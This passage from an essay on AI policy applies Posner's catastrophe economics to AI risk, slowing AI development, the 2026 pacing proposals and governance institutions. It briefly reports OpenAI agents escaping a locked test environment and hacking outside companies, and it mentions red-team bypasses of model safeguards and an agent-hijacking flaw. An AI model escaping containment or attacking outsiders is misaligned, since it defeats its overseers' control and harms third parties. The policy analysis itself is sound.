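The effectiveness term measures the same thing as Parson's a. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, s is about 1.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $500 billion a year for the United States.

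In his full model, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if people don't care about future generations. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead, the best policy is to spend nothing. When Jones drew the inputs at random ten million times, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

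Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure with another economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even a 1 percent risk, and they conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But Parson's distinction between totals and margins fully applies here, because their figure is for removing the risk completely, which no available measure would do.

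There is very little evidence about what spending on AI safety achieves. Posner adds that hurried projects cost more because they pull workers and capital from other jobs. AI safety has few trained researchers, so it would run into this problem long before spending reached 15 percent of GDP. Still, donors' $1.8 billion is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of American GDP. Anyone defending so low a figure has to believe that the risk is very small, that others are spending far more, or that additional money would accomplish almost nothing.

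### The value of waiting

Posner's second tool is for cases where people expect to learn more. His example is climate change. He starts by assuming a 70 percent chance that warming will cause a $1 trillion loss, in today's money, in twenty years. Controls costing $500 billion now would prevent it. Since the expected loss is $700 billion, the controls seem worth buying.

Now suppose that in ten years scientists will know for certain whether the loss is coming, and that controls adopted then would still prevent it. Waiting is cheaper because money spent in ten years costs less in today's terms, and there is a 30 percent chance that nobody will have to spend it.

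Posner also considers a modest first step. If $100 billion of controls today pushed industry to develop better technology, the full controls might cost only $250 billion in ten years. Taking this step amounts to buying an option, the right to do something later at a known price. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The idea is sound, but Posner got the arithmetic wrong. At his discount rate of 3 percent, a dollar spent in ten years costs about 74 cents today.

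| Item | Posner's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion spent in ten years | $425 billion | $372 billion |
| The same, with a 70 percent chance of having to pay | $297.5 billion | $260 billion |
| $250 billion in ten years, with a 70 percent chance of having to pay | $170 billion | $130 billion |
| Saving from the early step | $127.5 billion | $130 billion |

The mistakes nearly cancel, so Posner's conclusion stands. Full controls today cost $500 billion, waiting alone costs $260 billion, and taking the early step and then waiting costs $230 billion in total. Spending $100 billion on the early step saves about $130 billion later.

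But spending $100 billion on the early step pays off only because the loss is so likely. The step cuts the later cost by $186 billion in today's money if the controls turn out to be necessary, so the chance of that must be at least 54 percent for the step to be worthwhile. At a 10 percent chance, the expected saving is less than $19 billion. Most of Posner's catastrophes are far less likely than that, so on this argument alone it would be better to wait before acting on them.

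### When harm can come first

In the example, harm also cannot occur before scientists have their answer. Posner recognizes this and asks what happens if the loss might occur in ten years, when it is too late to prevent it. He gives no figures for that case. Let q be the chance, out of the total 70 percent, that harm comes before the answer does, and let L be the loss in billions of dollars. Waiting then costs 260 + q(L − 372), and acting now costs 500.

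| Size of the loss | Acting now is cheaper if the chance of early harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 38 percent |
| $10 trillion | 2.5 percent |
| $100 trillion | 0.24 percent |
| $3.4 quadrillion | 0.007 percent (1 in 14,000) |

Waiting is still the better policy for an ordinary loss unless early harm is quite likely, but when the possible loss is as large as the death of every American, a small chance of acting too late outweighs everything that waiting could save. This conclusion depends on the $500 billion of controls working, which is much safer to assume for a known pollutant than for a technology that nobody has built yet.

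Posner would have favoured waiting on gradual climate change if emissions were easy to reverse, but carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere much more slowly than people add it. With AI, reversibility depends on how a model is released. A government can still act late against a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as the American government did in June 2026, but it has to make any decision about a model with public weights before the weights are published. The case for acting on incomplete evidence is therefore much stronger when a developer plans to publish weights than when it sells access.

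### A speed limit for technology

In Posner's example, knowledge arrives after ten years whatever anybody does. With a new technology, some knowledge comes only from building and using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes both "learning by waiting", which happens as time passes, and "learning by doing", which happens as a firm scales the technology up.

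The technology in their model is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. A higher level of the technology brings more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. A firm chooses the level in each period and can never lower it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society is, either because other people bear part of the harm or because it would take an outsized share of the gains. The regulator may use taxes, caps or any mix of the two. Since it doesn't know what the firm knows or how reckless the firm is, it judges each policy by the worst result that could follow.

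The best policy is a simple one that Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go beyond that path. Below the limit, the firm pays nothing and does as it likes. The regulator adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy.

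Their first theorem is that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can improve on the path the regulator would have chosen. The speed limit never does worse than that path. A firm that likes to gamble will go slower than the limit only if it has seen bad news or wants to be able to stop when bad news comes. Society is more cautious than the firm, so it gains from the firm's restraint too.

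The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Some taxes could initially give the same guarantee as the speed limit, but the regulator would later find that a different tax worked better, and firms would expect the change. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon. According to the paper, the results still hold if going slower also gives people time to make the technology safer.

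These theorems do not determine how strict the limit should be. A regulator who thinks the technology is probably good will set a high limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level, and who sets it, to democratic debate. They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models "seems premature" in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. That is reasonable evidence about the models of 2023 to 2026, but a good outcome would have been likely even if developing and using them had carried a 5 percent chance of disaster.

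The model is a poor fit for AI in other ways. It has only one firm, so no rival can overtake a developer that slows down. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's level and enforce the limit perfectly. In practice, lawmakers have had to rely on compute thresholds, which are already becoming a less accurate measure of what models can do. The limit also depends on how much the regulator knows. If officials learn little about unreleased models, they will hold back good technology or let bad technology through, and the theorems show only that no other policy would have had a better worst case.

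How fast to adopt a technology depends heavily on how society learns about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that learns about the dangers as time passes and cannot undo the damage. According to the summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Jones and Gan, 2026), the best policy in this model is to delay adoption or spread it out. Gan contrasts this with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn from adoption and faster adoption is generally better.

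Both kinds of learning matter for AI. People found many of chatbots' faults only after millions had used them, which supports Gans. But a company can test in private whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and learning this through wide use would be very dangerous.

### The case against acting early

Early rules rest on guesses, which are often wrong. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act barely covered the general-purpose models that soon dominated the field. Sometimes the feared danger doesn't exist at all. In the 1970s, some physicists wondered whether an accelerator at Berkeley might create a superdense form of matter that would swallow the earth. According to Kapusta, a committee met for a day and a half in January 1978, unanimously rejected the idea and recommended no special precautions. A precautionary ban would have stopped a new branch of nuclear physics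 for no benefit. But the committee met several years after the first experiments, and its one-page report was so obscure that the laboratory director's office later had no record of it. The physicists were right, but their procedure would have been inadequate if the danger had been real.

A mistaken rule can also last a long time. Politicians have as little time to repeal an outdated law as they had to pass it, and companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep it as a barrier to newcomers. Officials face public anger if they approve something harmful, but few people notice when a rule keeps a useful product from appearing. A law that nobody can repeal is like the $500 billion of controls in Posner's example, since society pays for it whether or not the danger was real. The option argument is therefore a reason to avoid permanent rules as well as permanent harm.

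American and European experience with AI supports this objection less than one might expect. President Trump revoked the Biden order within fifteen months of its signing, and the European Union postponed its high-risk duties before they applied. So far, governments have found AI rules easy to weaken, though this may get harder as more of the rules become statutes backed by agencies and budgets.

The most serious drawback of early rules is the loss of the good that a technology would have done. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. AI could do similar good by speeding up medical research. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would eventually reduce that number by 1 percent, a year's delay would mean around 600,000 more deaths. Anyone who values lives lost in a disaster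 at $10 million each has to value these lives at the same amount. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

This argument weakens when civilization is at risk. In one version of Clancy's model, with the experts' extinction forecasts, speeding up science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and trusts the superforecasters' lower forecasts can therefore consistently oppose early restrictions.

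Holding a technology back can also be dangerous. Gan separates the risk of creating a more capable AI system from the risk of living with one. If developers move more slowly, they take the same steps but spend more months at each level, and each month brings new chances for misuse or loss of control. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make the systems safer. Other economists, including Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, have shown that if the present situation is dangerous and a richer society would spend more on safety, faster development can lower the total risk.

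Safety doesn't always require delay, however. Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on stronger models. In one scenario the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. Moving computing power from customers to safety research reduces it to 14 percent without delaying any new capability, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. Gan stresses that these numbers follow from judgments about risk and are not estimates. They depend on the assumption that more computing power brings more safety, which also makes Jones's calculation uncertain.

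These objections are strong against expensive rules that are hard to undo and depend on a guess about how the technology will develop, but weaker against cheap measures that produce information, such as testing models and reporting the results. Like the $100 billion in Posner's example, such measures make a later decision easier and cost relatively little if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A government that does nothing also relies on a guess, namely that the harm will be small or will come slowly enough to correct.

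### Posner's faith in fast science

Posner would do little about gradual warming. He writes that if the worst effects are at least fifty years away, it makes sense to avoid heavy costs and "wait for science to offer a low-cost solution". He therefore relies on rapid progress to make warming manageable, though in the rest of his book rapid progress is what makes technology dangerous.

Strictly speaking, Posner's claim that institutions are slow is compatible with looking to technology for a remedy, because an invention that removes a danger spares institutions the work. He also looks to technology to address abrupt warming, and wants a heavy tax on emissions mainly because it would push companies to invent cleaner technology sooner. But a legislature has to pass that tax before the climate reaches a tipping point, and nobody knows where that point is. If lawmakers are as slow as Posner says,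 the tax may also come too late.

The comparable hope for AI is that AI systems will do the safety research. Solar panels can replace coal without making coal more dangerous, but Gan notes that genuine safety research can also make AI systems more capable. A system able to solve the hardest safety problems might be one of the systems people are worried about. A government that relied on this would have to trust the AI systems' research before it had a proven way to check it.

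## Slowing AI development

A government that doesn't want to rely on AI systems for safety research could slow AI development to give people more time to do it. Posner tentatively suggested slowing progress as a response to scientific accidents, the class in which he put AI, because technology causes them. His reasoning doesn't apply to asteroids, since slower progress would only leave people with worse telescopes and rockets for detecting and deflecting them.

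The suggestion to slow AI development has become more pressing because AI now helps to build AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Lawmakers can use AI to draft a bill, but people still need time for hearings, bargaining and votes.

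Suppose control takes about a year to arrive, as California's SB 53 did. If time horizons keep doubling every 110 days, they will grow about tenfold in that year. If help from AI cut the doubling time to 55 days, they would grow about a hundredfold, because halving the doubling time squares the growth.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of how fast AI research is moving, since writing code is only part of research and may not be the slowest part.

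Much better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. On their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

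Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes the work roughly two-thirds faster. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

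Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes three stages in the use of AI to develop AI. In the first, people design the experiments and AI helps. In the second, AI does most of the work under human supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor alone. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the third stage and thinks the industry is in the second. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both at that stage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

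Even a developer may be slow to notice how much AI is speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not say until the autumn that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

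Forecasts of the third stage are much less certain. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. A bottleneck could make the extrapolation wrong. METR saw no obvious one, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge it. However, forecasters have recently underestimated the speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

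### The proposals of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. On 28 July employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, Amodei among them, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later.

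Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter on similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The modest request made the letter easy to sign, but it still served a purpose. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that unless companies and governments lay the groundwork first, they will be unable to coordinate in an emergency or will have to use much worse methods.

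In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower growth in capabilities for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that an equally disobedient group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed within hours. Parekh adds that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and that officials in Washington called the warning a hoax.

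On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts, which Parekh summarizes:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
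3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. Above certain levels of capability, companies may not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. Others want a full halt. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports.

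One of Amodei's arguments for pacing also supports Sanders. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are an almost endless source of insight. If so, researchers could spend years on them without training anything stronger. His case against a halt therefore depends mainly on his fear of authoritarian rivals.

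David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in December. Some details of the plan count against the charge, since small companies would be exempt and the wait would most disadvantage whoever had the strongest model. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Scientific American notes that the company called for a pause mechanism in June, days after confidentially filing to go public, and that some sceptics see such announcements as business strategy.

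Sacks's worry is stronger when applied to the evaluators. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job there and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. Evaluators, like government regulators, depend on the few experts that developers also want to hire.

Congress is unlikely to pass Amodei's plan soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats will control both houses from January, but as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, any law would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each house to override. Even a bill introduced in January that moved as quickly as SB 53 would take effect only around the end of 2027, when, by Todd's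 extrapolation, AI research would be close to fully automated.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days could achieve

Suppose a company takes c days to get from one generation of models to the next, and the law adds a wait of w days. If all progress depended on the newest model, each cycle would take c + w days, and the pace would fall by a fraction w/(c + w). The table shows this reduction for Amodei's proposed range and for a shorter, 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted on its own.

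| Days per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 7 percent | 25 percent | 33 percent |
| 90 | 13 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 | 32 percent | 67 percent | 75 percent |

The real reductions would be smaller, because researchers and older models would continue to work during the wait. But a fixed wait has more effect as the cycles get shorter. With a 90-day wait, no company could use more than about four successive generations a year, each to improve the next, however good AI became at research. The wait would therefore slow today's development only slightly but greatly slow the runaway development that Amodei fears. Customers could also keep using existing models, so the wait would sacrifice less of AI's benefit than a general pause would.

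The rule would need a careful definition of "significantly more capable". Otherwise, a company could release a series of improvements to its own researchers, each too small to trigger the waiting period. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

Ninety days, the longest wait Amodei suggests, is too short for writing a law. The European Union's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, and even SB 53 took about four times as long as the proposed wait. But ninety days is long enough for outsiders to examine a model, since METR spent 78 days at Anthropic. If officials already had the power to block a model, which the second part of the plan would give them, they could act on such an examination before the wait ended. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to act within days.

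A delay without that power would do little more than give a company time to fix problems it wanted to fix, though that can still be useful. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's claim that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but outsiders can't tell how many of them were serious.

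### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out the protections the company would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise on 24 February 2026. In a statement quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

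This reasoning may well be correct, but it was just as available in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt a company, which is also when the company has most reason to withdraw the promise. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic lists three further versions issued by 26 May. Frequent revision is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely much on a policy that changes every month or so.

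Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic was restraining itself more than before. It had delayed its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training a frontier model, it now waited 14 days before using it to improve future models, although safety researchers could use it at once. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

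The size of the steps shows how far one company thinks it can go. Constantin quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he would impose by law. The Straits Times links this to pressure from investors, who had been able to buy the company's shares since earlier that month.

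The one lasting effect of voluntary policies has been on legislation. GovAI says company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators could require companies to publish and follow the kind of safety plans that some had already tried, but they did not adopt the promise to pause.

### The request to pause cryptography research

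In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptographic systems. The agency wanted a small team to do any further research in coordination with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

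The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Her argument is especially strong in cryptography, because a weakness in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it. If American companies stop looking, the code is no safer against a foreign government that continues. But a dangerous AI system doesn't exist until somebody builds it, so pausing development can prevent the danger.

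The NSA's request still has some merit. Replacing a code in banks, phones and power stations can take years, and an attack that becomes public halfway through does more harm than one that nobody has found. A pause helps if it allows time for repairs before anyone else finds the flaw, but outsiders don't know how long those repairs would take. The NSA is also poorly placed to judge, because it breaks codes and so has its own reasons to keep weaknesses quiet.

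### Rivals and open-weight models

Goldwasser's objection applies to AI development in general. If the leading companies slow down and others don't, the others catch up. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best model with public weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

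These gaps limit what a slowdown by the leaders can achieve. Suppose a dangerous capability is X months away at the present pace, and the leaders slow to a fraction r of that pace while the followers, who are m months behind, do not slow down. The leaders then reach it after X/r months and the followers after X + m months. The capability arrives at the earlier of these two times, so the slowdown can delay it by at most m months.

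For example, if the capability is a year away and the leaders slow to two-thirds of their pace, they would need 18 months to reach it. A 90-day wait with 180-day generations would slow them by at most this much. A developer three months behind would need 15 months, so the slowdown would delay the capability by only three months, and the first model with the dangerous ability would have public weights that nobody could recall. If the follower were a year behind, the leaders would still arrive first, and the delay would be six months.

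Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, but he says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. By his figures, American restraint alone would gain a year at most, the low end of what he hopes for. His plan therefore requires Chinese cooperation or a longer American lead, which is presumably why he wants tighter export controls.

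The calculation is too pessimistic if the followers depend on the leaders. Some developers use a shortcut called distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger ones. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If the leaders released nothing new, these followers would have less to copy and might slow down too. Raschka's figure also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies haven't released, so the real lead is longer than three months.

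But the lead also lets defenders use a model that is good at finding security flaws to repair software before attackers have anything as good. If the leading companies slow down and the followers don't, defenders will have less time to do this. This is a reason to delay research on stronger models but let defensive work continue, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does.

Some people doubt that even American companies would keep to an agreement. A critic quoted by Scientific American said that Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk endorsed Amodei's call three months later, but endorsing an essay did not require him to give anything up.

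### Verification, treaties and short delays

Companies would find it easier to hold back if they could see their rivals doing the same. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the key to any agreement on pace. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. METR's visit shows that a company can admit outsiders and keep operating. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, consider the findings significant because companies had been the main source of information about the technology and its risks.

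The visit also shows how weak access by invitation is. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and work on capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An evaluator would need this information to tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so. METR also acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would not face that risk.

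Checking a foreign country's companies is much harder. As a first step, the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. A hotline helps governments respond to an accident but doesn't limit anyone's research. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping advanced chips from it. Chinese leaders might see this as a request to accept permanent second place, much as Soviet leaders distrusted the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons. But a government that fears losing control of its own systems has a reason to want a slower race even if it is behind.

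Without an agreement, a delay of a few months may be all that is possible, and its value depends on its timing. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of technology speed limits allows for harms that become harder to repair as a technology grows, which favours slowing down early. Amodei's comparison with bacteria favours waiting until AI models are worth studying. The best time for a delay would be when models are strong enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from but too weak to do irreparable damage.

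The OpenAI agents that broke out in July fit this description fairly well, since researchers learned a good deal from them and they did their victims little harm. If Amodei is right that a similar group could cause catastrophic damage six to twelve months after his September essay, three extra months would lengthen that period by a quarter to a half.

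## Making public control faster

Three extra months help little if governments have nobody ready to use them. In his fourth chapter, Posner proposes institutions that might be ready, although Stone notes that Posner offered these proposals for discussion, not immediate action. The table pairs six of the proposals with their closest AI counterparts as of late 2026.

| Posner's proposal | Nearest AI counterpart | What it lacks |
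|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and judges who know some science | A chapter on AI in the American judges' guide to scientific evidence | Any duty to read it |
| A science court | Neutral experts whom ordinary judges can appoint | Regular use |
| A centre for catastrophic-risk assessment | The American and British testing institutes; the International AI Safety Report | Power to demand access |
| A federal board to review dangerous research | The US Commerce Department's export controls; the EU's AI Office | Published criteria (US); reach beyond the European market (EU) |
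| An international environmental agency | The UN scientific panel on AI | Power to set or enforce rules |
| An international bioweapons agency | None | |

### Courts that understand science

Posner would require law students to show competence in one natural science. Stone finds this odd because Posner had argued for cutting law school to two years and never works out whether the extra teaching would be worth its cost.

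The science court is a bigger change. Judges with scientific training would volunteer for its cases and decide them without a jury. Instead of watching lawyers question rival experts, the judge would sit at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure. *The Proposed “Science Court”*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, defends an earlier version by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, in which scientists would argue both sides of a factual dispute before other scientists. Fischhoff offers a cynic's explanation that scientists like such courts because they can settle their own disputes by the methods they know best.

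American federal judges can already appoint a neutral expert, but they seldom do. Their reference manual on scientific evidence added a chapter on AI at the end of 2025. But giving a question to experts evidently doesn't take it out of politics. Within weeks of publication, the Federal Judicial Center withdrew another new chapter, on climate science, after Republican state attorneys general complained.

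A better court might settle AI lawsuits sooner, but somebody has to sue first. A person can ask a judge to stop a dangerous project in advance only if they know it exists, and outsiders know very little about unreleased models.

### Institutes that test but cannot order

Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) complained that most of Posner's remedies did little about the bad incentives that had left society unprepared, and thought the centre for catastrophic-risk assessment came closest to addressing them. St. Cyr describes a centre that would bring together researchers and practitioners from several professions. Posner also considered "information markets", where people would trade predictions about particular risks. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out, so such markets would work better for smaller disasters.

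In December 2022 Congress ordered a general assessment of this kind. The research organization RAND published it in October 2024, covering AI along with asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. The law calls for an update every ten years, which is about right for asteroids but too slow for AI. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes giving agencies guidance on weighing catastrophic risks whenever they assess a policy, and using an executive order to make them report on those risks. That would help with the passivity Posner saw in White House review.

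Britain opened a government institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It reports a budget of about £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. By the end of 2025 it had tested over 30 models and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried, but doing so was getting harder. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting forbidden biological answers from one model, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

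The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards agency, NIST. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024. At their early 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would spend more than that on federal lobbying in a year. Even with a small budget, the center's staff found a flaw in 2025 that let an attacker hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

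Neither institute has its own legal power to demand a model or block a release, so each relies on companies to invite it in. This works well when a company wants to find its own mistakes, but badly when it has something to hide.

The European Union's AI Office, which has a staff of more than 125, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. Its fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office is the nearest thing to Posner's federal board, which, as Rosen describes it, could forbid any research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival. But the board could have stopped dangerous work wherever Americans did it, whether or not anyone planned to sell the result.

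### Panels without inspectors

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. About 100 experts contributed to the first edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 countries backed it. Bengio's team thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year, so it published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, before the second edition in February 2026.

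The UN General Assembly appointed its own scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The 40 members serve for three years and report annually, on civilian uses only. They advise governments but have no power over them. The US vote suggests that the country with the strongest models may not want the advice.

Posner had much tougher bodies in mind. His environmental agency, under the United Nations, would enforce treaties. His bioweapons agency would set security standards for laboratories, keep dangerous people from getting training or deadly germs, and regulate what scientists publish. He thought of putting it inside the World Health Organization, or perhaps Interpol, since the WHO is not used to police work.

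Stone doubts that either agency could make a powerful country obey, and would look to large markets instead. When he wrote, California accounted for about a tenth of new cars sold in the United States, so a strict state limit on emissions might persuade carmakers to build every car to that standard. He admits that they might build two versions instead. An AI developer can likewise switch off a feature such as image editing in one place. Varying the safety measures used in training is much harder, because a company trains the model once and sells it everywhere. State and European rules on training could therefore protect people elsewhere, unless the company gives up the regulated market.

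### Five ways to write faster rules

Governance lag is the time it takes to notice a danger, decide on a rule, and enforce it. Testing institutes and scientific panels mostly speed up the first step. Other designs speed up deciding and enforcing.

**Delegated powers and technical standards.** A legislature, or a group of governments, can shorten decisions by agreeing on the aim and letting a smaller or quicker process adjust the details. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the treaty's list, by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. The change binds every member about six months after official notice, without new ratification. Governments first used this power in 1990, three years after adopting the treaty.

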